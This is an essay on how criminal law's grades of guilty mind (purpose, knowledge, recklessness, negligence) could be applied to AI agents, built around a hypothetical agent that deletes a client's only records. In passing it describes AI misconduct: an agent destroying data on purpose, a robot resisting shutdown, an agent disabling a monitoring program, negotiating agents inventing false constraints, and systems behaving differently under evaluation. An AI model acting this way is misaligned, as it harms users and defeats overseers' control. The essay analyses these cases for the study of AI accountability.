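# Intent, knowledge, recklessness and motive in criminal law as a model for grading AI misconduct

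## How criminal law grades guilt by state of mind

Criminal law grades wrongdoing partly by what happened and partly by the offender's state of mind. A driver who deliberately runs down and kills an enemy and a driver who kills a stranger while reading a phone have each caused one death, but nearly every legal system treats these as different crimes with very different sentences. The same distinctions could be used to judge AI systems, because software can now do things that would count as misconduct in a person, such as deleting files, sending messages, moving money or getting around a restriction. Investigators of such an incident will want to know whether the system aimed at the harm, expected it, knowingly risked it or missed it altogether. Lawyers have worked on that question about people for centuries, and their terms are precise enough to try applying to AI systems.

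### Act and guilty mind

A crime ordinarily consists of a prohibited act, omission or result (the *actus reus*) and the state of mind that the offense requires (the *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind"). Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for practising lawyers, explains that prosecutors must generally prove both. The exceptions are strict liability offenses, which require no proof of any state of mind for at least one element.

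The best-known modern statement of the scheme is the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). The institute, an association of American judges, practitioners and law professors, adopted the text in 1962 as a model for state legislatures to copy or adapt. Herbert Wechsler, who led the drafting, listed thirty-four state codes from 1962 to 1983 that it had influenced in some part. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states with provisions on state of mind that derive from the code, and considers those provisions the code's main influence on American criminal law. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for instance, a statute in force, keeps the code's four grades under their original names.

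Under the Code, a person can be guilty only if they acted voluntarily or failed to act when the law imposed a duty. Reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep and conduct under hypnosis are not voluntary. Thoughts alone are never enough for guilt.

### The four grades

Older American statutes relied on words such as "wilfully", whose meaning varied from one offense to another. Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code instead defines four grades of culpability.

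A person causes a result purposely when causing it is their "conscious object". People ordinarily call this intending the result, and the drafters made "intentionally" a synonym for "purposely". The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* gives the example of someone who pulls the trigger of a loaded gun to kill the victim. The killer's reason for wanting the victim dead, such as an inheritance, is the motive, which the commission treats separately.

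A person knowingly causes a result when he is aware that it is practically certain to follow from what he does. The standard classroom example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo. He does not want to kill the passengers and would be glad if they lived, but he knows that they will die.

A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation because it is the patient's best hope knowingly takes a substantial risk, but is not reckless, since the risk is justified. The disregard must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

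A person is negligent when they fail to notice the same kind of risk but should have noticed it. The Code again requires a gross departure, this time from the care a reasonable person would take, so an ordinary slip is not enough.

Purpose differs from knowledge in what the actor wanted. Knowledge and the grades below it depend on how much the actor was aware of, not on what the actor wanted. Proof of purpose satisfies an offense that requires only knowledge, and proof of knowledge satisfies one that requires only recklessness, so a prosecutor who cannot show that the defendant wanted the harm may still win by showing what the defendant foresaw. Where a statute does not specify a state of mind, the American Law Institute set recklessness as the minimum, and negligence suffices only if the legislature has provided for it.

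Homicide shows how much the grade of guilt affects the sentence. Every row of the table below involves the same act, causing the death of another human being. The prison terms are the maximum ordinary sentences under the Code's main formulation.

| State of mind as to the death | Offense | Class of felony | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or knowledge | Murder | First degree | Life |
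| Recklessness showing extreme indifference to human life | Murder | First degree | Life |
| Recklessness | Manslaughter | Second degree | Ten years |
| Negligence | Negligent homicide | Third degree | Five years |

The aircraft bomber and the contract killer are both in the top row, so the distinction between purpose and knowledge makes no difference to a murder charge. It matters a great deal for accomplices, who are usually liable for helping with someone else's crime only if they acted with the purpose of making it succeed. Just Security cites the failed prosecution of FedEx as an example. Prosecutors alleged that the company kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings. The judge reportedly doubted that they could prove FedEx intended illegal distribution, and they dropped the case four days into the trial.

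The second row shows that the four grades do not always determine the offence on their own. A man who fires into an occupied house for fun and kills someone may be guilty of murder even if he wanted nobody dead, because his recklessness is extreme. A deliberate killing, however, is reduced to manslaughter if the killer acted under extreme emotional disturbance for which there is a reasonable explanation or excuse.

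### One offense, several states of mind

The question "Did he do it intentionally?" is unclear until someone specifies what "it" refers to. Criminal lawyers divide the external side of an offense into conduct, circumstances, and results. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Advisory Group Memo 2* records that courts also use this division. Under the Code's method, called element analysis, the prosecution must prove a state of mind separately for each of these elements, and the required grade can differ from one to the next.

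In an offense of injuring a police officer, the conduct is the blow, the result is the injury, and the circumstance is that the victim is an officer. A man in a bar fight may hit his opponent on purpose, wanting to hurt him, without knowing that the opponent is an off-duty officer. Whether he is guilty of this offense depends on the state of mind the legislature required for the circumstance. If negligence is enough, he can be convicted if he should have realized that his opponent was an officer. If knowledge is required, he is guilty at most of ordinary assault.

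The tests change with the kind of element. A person can hardly make it his object that a stranger already is a police officer, so under the Model Penal Code he acts purposely toward a circumstance if he is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft is stricter and requires a desire that the circumstance exist, as when someone attacks an officer because the victim is an officer.

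Many statutes mention a state of mind only once and don't specify which elements of the offense it applies to. Under the Code, it applies to every material element unless the legislature plainly meant otherwise. England, who reviewed the case law on this rule, found that it had created new problems and proposed replacing it.

When a person's state of mind differs between elements, the lowest grade proved for any material element determines the seriousness of an offense that depends on the grade. The Code's explanatory notes give the example of a man who kills on purpose because he negligently believes he must do so to save his own life. Because his mistake about the need to kill was negligent, the law should treat him as it treats a negligent killer, which in the table above means five years rather than life.

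Other legal systems divide these mental states differently. English lawyers mostly separate act from mind and go no further, according to Child, writing on how to teach the subject in England and Wales. English courts also have no separate grade of knowledge for results. A jury may find that a defendant who foresaw a death as virtually certain intended it. German law has two main categories, intent (*Vorsatz*) and negligence (*Fahrlässigkeit*), with no general equivalent of recklessness between them. Someone who foresees a harm as possible and accepts it acts with the weakest form of intent, *dolus eventualis*, while someone who foresees it but trusts that it won't happen is only negligent. Much of what an American court would call reckless therefore counts as intentional in Germany, and the rest as negligent.

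### Why the law grades at all

The oldest reason for grading punishment by state of mind, and not by damage alone, is that people who choose to cause harm deserve more blame than people who cause it by mistake. The Code's stated purposes include protecting faultless conduct from condemnation as criminal and guarding offenders against disproportionate punishment, and both require some way of measuring fault.

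Deterrence is a second reason to grade guilt by state of mind. The threat of punishment works best on people who are thinking about the harm when they act. Critics of criminal negligence have long objected that the threat can't deter people from taking risks they haven't noticed. The usual reply is that it gives people a reason to look for risks before they act.

State of mind is also evidence of what a person will do next. A poisoner whose first dose fails is likely to try again, while a cook who mistook the mushrooms will probably take more care. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code lists among its purposes the control of people whose conduct shows that they are disposed to commit crimes. It also lists fair warning, which bears on state of mind because a person who knows what he is doing has had the chance to hold back. The Arizona Legislature's *Purposes*, the opening section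 of that state's criminal code, includes fair warning, proportionate penalties and deterrence.

These reasons mostly support the same ranking, but not always. A man who kills an abusive relative on purpose may never endanger anyone again, while a habitually inattentive truck driver is a continuing danger. The driver is more dangerous, but the four grades are based on desert, so they rank the intentional killer higher.

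Robinson (1997), in *A Functional Analysis of Criminal Law*, separates three jobs of criminal law: stating rules of conduct, deciding who is liable for breaking them, and grading how serious the violation was. State of mind matters mainly to the second and third. It usually has little to do with the first, because "do not kill" is the same instruction for everyone.

### AI agents and the deleted folder

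A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. It issues a command, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next command, often with nobody watching. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. An investigator can read it afterwards somewhat as a detective reads a suspect's notebook, though it may be incomplete or misleading.

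The Model Penal Code of 1962 defines an act as a bodily movement, which an AI agent cannot make. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a command that changes something outside the model. A chain of thought about whether to take a harmful step, with no command after it, corresponds to a thought without an act.

Suppose that a company's server is almost full and an employee tells an AI agent to free some disk space. The agent deletes a folder that holds the only copy of a client's records. The grade depends on facts not yet given:

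- Purpose: the agent deletes the folder so that the client will lose the records.
- Knowledge: the agent has found that no other copy exists and deletes the folder for the space, practically certain that the client will lose the records.
- Recklessness: the agent registers a serious risk that the folder is the only copy and deletes it without checking.
- Negligence: the agent never considers whether another copy exists, although the folder's name and the empty backup directory would have alerted any careful administrator.

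In all four versions the agent deletes the folder on purpose, so the company would learn almost nothing by asking only whether the deletion was intentional. The versions differ in the agent's state of mind about the circumstance (that this was the only copy) and the result (that the client lost the records), so element analysis matters for machines as much as for people.

The command is also identical. In the second version, the log may show a search for backups before the deletion. The first version might differ visibly from the others only in the chain of thought, or not at all.

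Words such as "registers" and "practically certain" come from descriptions of human minds. Applied to an agent, they can refer to functional states, which are defined by their role in producing behavior, without implying that the agent feels anything. For example, if an agent would have spared the folder had its search found a second copy, it has a state that functions partly like a belief about backups.

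### Grading, liability and punishment

The deleted folder raises three questions that are easy to confuse: which grade fits what the agent did, whether the company that built or deployed it is liable, and whether it makes sense to punish the agent.

The liability of makers and owners depends on their own state of mind. Just Security recounts the California case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbor after about thirty incidents in which they had threatened people and other dogs or been out of control. The state's supreme court held that the murder charge depended on whether Knoller had been aware that her conduct endangered someone's life. A similar question arose about Ford when Indiana prosecutors charged the company with reckless homicide over a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto that killed three people. The jury acquitted Ford. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe,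 Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

The agent's conduct can therefore be graded as more or less culpable than its developer's. A developer who took every sensible precaution might still have built the agent that knowingly destroys the records. If the agent only overlooked the backup problem, its developer might be reckless for ignoring a dozen reports of lost files.

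Most legal scholars are sceptical of punishing AI systems. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, distinguishes crimes that people commit with AI from crimes committed by AI, where the harm cannot be traced to any person's wrongful act. Some writers think the second kind is the best argument for punishing the system. Coco sides with the majority, who place responsibility on the humans behind the machine, and argues that punishing an AI system would be meaningless because it cannot suffer a penalty or feel guilt, and that it lacks the conscious awareness that intent and recklessness require.

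Only the second of these reasons, the argument from awareness, affects grading. A system that cannot suffer may still have destroyed the records in order to destroy them. An engineer who has to prevent a repetition needs to know whether it did, because adding a check for backups would not stop a system with that aim. But if "knowing" always means conscious knowing, the grades cannot apply literally to a system that is not conscious. The functional reading avoids that result, but it requires someone to specify, for each grade, what in the agent's behavior or internal workings would count as having an aim, expecting a result or noticing a risk.

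## Purpose and knowledge, and how to define them for a machine

A person can act with purpose, the highest of the four grades, without liking the result or thinking it likely. A patient goes to the dentist in order to have a tooth pulled, even though he dislikes it. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still acts with the purpose of killing, and he is guilty of murder if the shot kills his victim. Purpose also covers the steps a person takes to reach a goal. In 1960 an English court held that a man who offered a mayor a bribe in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt an official.

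### Oblique intention

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the term "oblique intention" for cases where a person foresees a result but does not aim at it. He imagined a hunter who shoots at a stag while realizing that the arrow is just as likely to hit King William II. Bentham held that if the arrow kills the king, the hunter has killed him intentionally, but obliquely. Lawyers now mostly use the term for side effects that the person thought almost certain. Bentham's hunter was far from certain of hitting the king, so an American court today would probably call him reckless.

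The leading English case on how certain a result must be before jurors may infer intent is *R v Woollin*, decided by the House of Lords in 1998. Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jurors that they could still convict him of murder if he had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they did. The Lords held that this direction blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and they reduced the conviction to manslaughter. They approved a direction that allows jurors to find intent only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this. In 2003 the Court of Appeal treated such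 foresight as evidence of intent rather than intent itself, but acknowledged that the two readings differ very little.

A man who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo has purpose as to getting the money and destroying the cargo, but only knowledge as to the passengers' deaths. Suppose the bomb has an even chance of going off. He is no longer practically certain that he will kill anyone, so under the literal wording of the Model Penal Code he lacks knowledge, even though he is sure that the passengers will die if his plan works. In 1993 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed closing this gap by asking what the defendant knew would happen if he succeeded in his purpose.

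An informal way to separate purpose from knowledge is to ask whether the plan would have failed without the result. If the bomb destroys the cargo but every passenger somehow survives, the plan has still worked because the bomber collects his money, so killing the passengers was not his purpose.

### A test for purpose

Computer scientists have turned that question into arithmetic. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, describes an agent by the probabilities it assigns to different accounts of how the world works and by the value, or utility, it places on each way things could turn out. The expected utility of an action *a*, written EU(*a*), is the sum of those values weighted by their probabilities. An agent intended the action itself if it had at least one alternative and none of the alternatives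 was better by its own reckoning:

EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*a′*) for every available action *a′*

A person having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so he does not intend his movements.

For results, the basic test is whether some other action would have been at least as good if the result had come about anyway. An agent that does *a* intends to affect a result *O* if, for some alternative *a′*,

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* as it would be under *a*)

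Suppose freed disk space is worth 10 to the AI agent that deletes a folder holding the only copy of a client's records. The act of deleting is worth −1 to the agent, and the loss of the records is worth 0. Deleting the folder is therefore worth 9 in total and leaving it alone is worth 0, so the agent deletes it. If the space were going to be freed anyway, leaving the folder alone would be worth 10 and deleting it 9. The agent would then have no reason to delete the folder, so it intended to free the space. If the records were going to be lost anyway, leaving the folder alone would still be worth 0 and deleting it 9. The agent would still delete the folder, so it did not intend the loss of the records.

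A second, destructive agent values the loss of the records at 5 and the space at 0. It also deletes the folder, for a net gain of 4, but the answers are reversed.

| What happens anyway | First agent: delete | First agent: leave alone | Destructive agent: delete | Destructive agent: leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The space becomes free | 9 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| The records disappear | 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

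The two agents issue the same command but differ in what would have stopped them.

An agent can also have two reasons for an act when either would have been enough. Suppose the space and the loss are each worth 3 and deleting still subtracts 1, so that deleting brings 5. If only one result would happen anyway, leaving the folder alone would bring 3, and the agent would still delete it. Testing one result at a time would therefore suggest that the agent intended neither. To avoid this, Halpern allows *O* to belong to a larger set of results, *O′*, and applies the inequality to the whole set. If both results would happen anyway, leaving the folder alone would bring 6, which is more than 5, so the agent intended both. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies the inequality. Without that condition, the first agent would count as intending the loss of the records,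 because the pair "space and loss" passes the test. For that agent the space passes alone, so the minimal set excludes the loss.

The answer depends on which alternatives are compared. In Halpern's example, a philanthropist named Daniel gains one unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports and loses one in overhead for running a program. One program supports five schools and four clinics, and the other supports two schools and five clinics. He picks the first, which is worth 8, and he seems to intend to support both the schools and the clinics. But if five schools would be funded anyway, the second program would be worth 9. The schools alone would then satisfy the inequality, and Daniel would count as intending to support only the schools. Comparing his choice only with doing nothing gives the sensible answer, that he intends both. Someone has to choose which alternatives to include,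 and this is harder for an AI agent with a command line, because it could have issued almost any command.

### From matters to outcomes

Halpern's inequality identifies which matter an agent wanted to affect, but not which outcome the agent wanted. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore added the requirement that the intended outcome be the best one possible under the agent's plan.

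*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that this addition gives odd results when luck is involved. Its example is a video recommender that scores a point whenever the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the recommender but has nothing to do with its choices. On the earlier definition, the recommender intends the watching only when the user is asleep, and not when addictive videos keep the user watching.

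Their replacement considers particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Call the agent's plan *π*. The agent intentionally causes *O* in circumstances *e* if there is an alternative plan *π̂*, a set of outcomes *Y* that includes *O*, and a set of circumstances *W* that includes *e*, such that

EU(*π*) ≤ EU(*π̂*, with *Y* as under *π* in the circumstances *W*)

and nothing could drop out of *Y* or *W* without breaking the inequality. (The full definition allows each outcome its own set of circumstances.) In words, some other plan would have been just as good if the outcome had been certain in exactly those circumstances. The sleeping user falls outside *W*, because she would "watch" whatever the recommender chose.

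Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. Louis, a character from the philosophical literature, does not meet the first condition. He is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Because Louis did not know who the pedestrian was, he did not intentionally kill his uncle by running him over. Under the second condition, we can tell without any arithmetic that losing the records was not the first folder agent's purpose, because their loss makes no difference to its utility.

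Means count as intended here, as in law. A robot on its way to fetch coffee may resist people who try to switch it off. If they could not succeed, it would not resist, so it intends to stay on, even if it does not value staying on for its own sake. By the same reasoning, an agent that disables a monitoring program to finish its task does so on purpose, and finishing the task is its motive.

### A test for knowledge

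None of these inequalities tests for knowledge. Their result for the records is the same whether the agent searched for backups and found none or never considered backups. Ward and colleagues deliberately cover only what lawyers call direct intent. They take the distinction between direct and indirect intent, and a list of requirements for any definition of algorithmic intent, from the computer scientist Hal Ashton, who started from criminal law.

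Direct intent in this legal form has four conditions: the agent could have acted otherwise, it can observe or infer the result, it foresees that its action can cause the result, and it aims at the result. The last is the hardest to check in a machine, but a counterfactual test can stand in for it. The agent aims at *x* by doing *a* if it would have chosen another action had *a* been unable to produce *x*. Halpern's test instead supposes that the result will happen whatever the agent does. An investigator could apply the counterfactual test to the folder by backing up the records, so that deletion could not destroy them, and running the agent again. The first agent would delete the folder as before. The destructive agent would leave it alone, because deletion would bring no gain and a penalty of 1. The agent with two reasons would still delete the folder to free space, so this test misses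 its second reason.

Checking whether a system still acts the same way when the suspected result is no longer possible works well for offenses defined mostly by purpose. American law forbids traders to place an order "with the intent to cancel" it before execution, a practice called spoofing, which misleads other traders about supply or demand. A program that has learned to trade by trial and error might cancel nearly all its orders for innocent reasons, such as changing prices, so the cancellation rate alone doesn't show whether it intended to cancel them when it placed them. Testing whether the program still places the orders in a simulated market that doesn't allow cancellation would be more informative.

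Oblique intent, which roughly matches the American grade of knowledge, needs the agent's probabilities. An agent obliquely intends *x* by doing *a* if it intends some other result *y*, *y* is not the avoidance of *x*, and by the agent's own estimate

Pr(*x* given *a*) ≈ 1, or Pr(*x* given *a* and *y*) ≈ 1

In words, the agent is almost certain that the side effect will follow from its action, or will follow if the action succeeds. An agent that has confirmed there is no other copy meets the test for the loss of the records. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a forgotten backup, it puts the chance of loss at only 70 percent and is at most reckless. The second probability, which assumes the action succeeds, covers the unreliable bomb. If file permissions block half of all deletions, the command has a 50 percent chance of destroying the records, but their loss is certain if the command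 frees the space. The clause about avoidance excludes the surgeon who thinks the patient will almost certainly die on the table but operates to prevent that death.

English and American law put no figure on virtual or practical certainty, so someone grading an AI agent would have to choose one, and that choice would determine whether an estimate of 97 percent counted as knowledge or recklessness. The test for knowledge still has the practical advantage that, apart from the clause about avoidance, it requires evidence of what the agent expected but not of what it was trying to achieve.

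### Where the tests break

The folder example assumed the very thing an investigator would most like to find out. Nobody can read the values 10, 1 and 0 out of a language model, and there may be no such numbers to find. Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that does without them. Write Γ(*M*) for the plan that an agent adopts in an environment *M*. The agent behaviorally intends an outcome if, for a minimal set *Y* that includes the outcome,

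Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*, with *Y* as under the original plan)

Under the behavioral definition from Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome if it would change its behavior once that outcome was certain anyway. They prove that this agrees with their other definition if the agent picks the best available plan in every altered environment and switches plans only for a strict gain. Real systems don't meet these conditions, and Ward and colleagues concede that the behavioral definition may ascribe intent to a very wide range of things. For example, it seems to imply that a thermostat intends to warm a room if it turns off the heating when someone lights a fire.

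Full testing is also impractical. With twenty relevant outcomes, each one belongs to more than half a million sets of outcomes. A language model may act differently in two identical runs, so a single run under changed conditions proves little. An investigator would have to compare rates, such as how often the agent deletes the folder in a hundred runs with a full disk and in a hundred with free space.

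The result also depends on how the modeler divides up events. The first agent does not count as intending the loss because "space freed" and "records lost" are separate variables. In a cruder model with the single variable "folder gone", we can say only that the agent intended the folder to be gone. A defense lawyer would want the finer division and a prosecutor the cruder one, and the formulas work with either.

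Habit causes a different problem for the behavioral definition. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level. The behavioral definition implies that it had not intended to get the coin, no matter how many coins it had collected. An AI agent could similarly have learned in training to delete the largest folder whenever someone asks it to clean up. If it does so even when the disk has plenty of room, then under the definition it has no purpose to free space. People have such habits too. A man who drives to the office out of habit on his day off is still driving intentionally.

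Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that intent does not require planning. They discuss model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation, without learning to predict what the action will do. Once trained, it looks up its next action. They cite a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which a person intends a result if he wants it, believes his act might bring it about and acts because of that belief. This definition does not require planning, and philosophers of action already accept that habitual acts can be intentional.

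Ashton and Franklin also raise an objection to their own view. The law excuses automatism, such as harm done while asleep, and a program that only looks up its next move may be more like a sleepwalker than a commuter. The objection is strongest against Duff's second condition, because a stored score for "delete" reflects past rewards and need not represent the disk space, the records or anything else that deletion affects. One could perhaps say such a program aims at whatever earned it rewards, but it is much harder to see how it could know that the client would lose the records.

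The test for intent may change a language model's goal. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, that the user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. The model urged the user to call an ambulance and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin, and they concluded that it had intended to get an ambulance to the user. But a sentence added to the prompt can change the model's goal as well as its information. If an agent is deleting files and reads "the disk already has enough space", it might stop because its aim is satisfied, or because it takes the sentence as a request to stop.

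An investigator could avoid part of this problem by actually freeing space on the disk and letting the agent discover it. The rest would remain, because a language model's apparent aims depend on the instructions, examples and role in its prompt, and utilities inferred under one prompt may not hold under another. This matters less for grading than for prediction. A court asks what the defendant's purpose was at the time of the act, so an investigator can keep the prompt as it was up to the harmful command and vary only the state of the disk. If a trivial rewording reverses the result, the purpose found under the original prompt is poor evidence of what the agent will do next. If the behavior varies without any pattern, the agent may have had no purpose.

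### Whether machines can intend at all

Some writers think all such tests measure the wrong thing. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay cite the philosopher John Searle, who argued that computers have at most derived intentionality. On his view, their states are about something only because people have given them meaning. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and would apply objective standards to the people responsible for them. Ward and colleagues cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who warns against applying words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to AI systems because they encourage people to treat the systems as human.

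Functionalists reply that a state is an intention if it guides behavior in the right way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a system's behavior by goals and reasons instead of by its mechanism. On this view, we can reasonably say that the destructive agent intends the records to be lost, because that is the simplest description of when it deletes the folder and when it doesn't.

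Folder experiments cannot settle this dispute. Someone who thinks that intent requires consciousness, or meaning that does not come from a designer, can accept every number in the table and still deny that either agent intends anything. But they must accept that the agents differ, and that adding a backup changes the behavior of one and not the other. Their denial matters mainly for blame, since a system with no experience of its own may well deserve none.

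Gervais and Nay try to avoid the dispute by arguing that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never a report on inner states. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. American courts convict companies, which have no minds, and juries infer intent from circumstances in almost every criminal trial. They conclude that the useful question is when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional.

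The argument works well for contracts, where people need to rely on what others say. It is weaker for crime, which Gervais and Nay call a harder problem. Juries infer intent from conduct, but that does not show that intent is only an inference. Woollin escaped a murder conviction because the trial judge had described the wrong state of mind to the jury, which would be a strange reason if his state of mind did not matter. An objective version of intent is possible, and English law once came close to the one Gervais and Nay describe. In the murder case *DPP v Smith*, the House of Lords held in 1960 that a man could be presumed to intend the natural and probable results of his acts. Parliament reversed the rule in 1967.

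Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional: autonomy and initiative, persistence toward a goal, whether the system induces people to rely on it, opacity, and the setting in which someone deploys it. Only the first two describe how the system pursues an end. Opacity would even mislead a grader. If nobody can explain why an agent deleted a folder, that may be a good reason to make its owner pay, but it is no reason to think the agent was trying to destroy the records. Gervais and Nay use the system's conduct to assign responsibility to people, not to grade the system. They refuse to ascribe mens rea to it because nobody can meaningfully punish, deter or shame it.

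They also ran two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the researchers introduced missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent never changed its goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often with all four kinds of failure at once than in the mildest trials, apparently because small fixes were useless and it had to try a different approach. In the second, two agents negotiated a software license in a hundred sessions. They reached agreement every time, and they invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

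The server trials are evidence that an agent can keep pursuing an assigned goal despite obstacles, which supports the finding that it acted with purpose toward that goal. They don't show whether an agent intends the side effects. Both folder agents might work around a dozen errors to delete the same folder, and their persistence would not show which of them wanted the records gone. The invented budget limits are closer to misconduct. One could test whether the agent meant to mislead by telling it that the other side would accept its price anyway and seeing whether it still made the false claim. The results also need to be replicated independently, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human direction.

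### Scoring functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a way to measure how far a system behaves like an intentional actor, without claiming that it is conscious. Raters would give it 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions: purpose (a stable objective), foresight (anticipating consequences), volition (acting without being told to), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan despite interruptions) and coherence (fitting means to ends). The score is the plain average:

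(P + F + V + T + C) / 5

An average score below 1 puts the system at level 0, the most reactive. Level 1 starts at an average of 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3 and level 4 at 3.6. Systems at higher levels should have more human oversight. Raters would base their scores on planning exercises, tasks with several tools, and stress tests that disturb the system's work. Chiappetta and Mahari score only an imaginary assistant that drafts commercial contracts, which they place at about 3.0, or level 3.

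The score describes a system's general habits of action, not its aim in a particular act. The two folder agents could therefore get the same score, even though one destroyed the records deliberately and the other did not care about them. Suppose they run on the same software, with the same memory and planning ability, and each earns 3 for purpose, 3 for foresight, 2 for volition, 3 for commitment and 4 for coherence. Both would average 3.0.

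Averaging also hides the distinction between purpose and knowledge. A system that scores 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else averages 3.2, as does one that scores 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else. Both are graded level 3, although the first could hardly know that a side effect was coming and the second has no stable objective. A small scoring difference can also change the level. If a rater takes one point off a single dimension, the contract assistant's average falls from 3.0 to 2.8, which puts it at level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari call the thresholds provisional. They also say that nobody has validated the method, that agreement between raters is an open problem, and that a system might behave differently under evaluation.

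The separate scores may be more useful than the average. A court must find that a small child could form an intention before it asks whether he did, and a low foresight score could similarly cast doubt on a claim that a system knew what would follow. Chiappetta and Mahari would also use the scores in design, for example to reduce a system's foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans. That could be a mistake for the folder agent. If it cannot look far enough ahead to see that the client will lose the records, it cannot destroy them knowingly, but it may well delete them more often.

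## Recklessness and negligence

An AI agent that destroys a client's records without expecting to may still be reckless or negligent. Under the Model Penal Code, both require a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a gross deviation from proper conduct, but only a reckless person is aware of the risk.

A criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong calls awareness a subjective test and justification an objective one. Jurors judge awareness by what was in the defendant's mind and justification by how a reasonable person would have viewed the risk, even if the defendant sincerely thought it worth taking. The Code gives no percentage for "substantial". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state provision modelled on the Code, treats a precise definition as impossible.

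### A one-minute check

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the folder the agent is about to delete holds the only copy of the client's records, and that losing them would cost $50,000. The expected loss is

0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000

The agent could find out by searching the backups for one minute. If a minute's delay costs $1, skipping the search is unjustified, because it saves $1 but carries an expected loss of $1,000. The search would be worth making even if the chance of loss were as low as 1 in 50,000. But if the full disk has taken down an online shop that loses $5,000 a minute, the agent is justified in deleting the folder at once, even though the risk to the records is the same.

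The size of the gap also matters. Skipping the search at $1 is probably a gross deviation from proper conduct. If the search cost $900, skipping it would still be a mistake on these figures, but hardly a gross deviation.

The calculation does not show whether the agent was aware of the risk, because an investigator can work out the $1,000 afterwards from the company's records alone. The result is the same for a reckless agent that put the chance at 2 percent and deleted the folder anyway as for an agent that never thought about backups and was at most negligent.

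The probability to use depends on what the agent knew, because under the Code, a risk is judged in light of the circumstances known to the actor. If the agent had read a log that wrongly showed a successful backup from the night before, the chance of loss might reasonably have looked like 1 in 100,000, which makes the expected loss 50 cents. Skipping a $1 search would then have been justified, even though the folder was the only copy.

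### From *Caldwell* to *R v G*

For two decades English courts could convict people of reckless damage even if they had not noticed the risk. The earlier rule, from *R v Cunningham* (1957), required a defendant to foresee the harm and take the risk anyway. In 1981 the House of Lords ruled on the case of Caldwell, who had got drunk and set fire to the hotel where he worked. Lord Diplock held that someone who creates an obvious risk of damage is reckless if he recognizes the risk and goes on, or if he gives it no thought. Crosby (2008), in *Recklessness*, explains that Diplock considered the two states of mind equally blameworthy and thought it unrealistic to ask jurors to decide whether a defendant had noticed a risk or had not troubled to think.

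*Recklessness Redefined*, a 1981 article by the legal scholar Glanville Williams, called the ruling, taken at face value, a "slap-happy repudiation" of the concept the courts had been developing. Critics also found a gap in the ruling, because a defendant who thought about the risk and wrongly decided that there was none had neither recognized a risk nor failed to think about it. In *Shimmen*, the defendant argued that he fell within this gap. The appeal court held that he was reckless because he had still recognized some risk, believing only that he had reduced it as far as possible.

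Worse, the risk only had to be obvious to an ordinary prudent person. In *Elliott v C*, the court therefore held that a girl with learning difficulties had been reckless, without asking whether she could have seen the danger.

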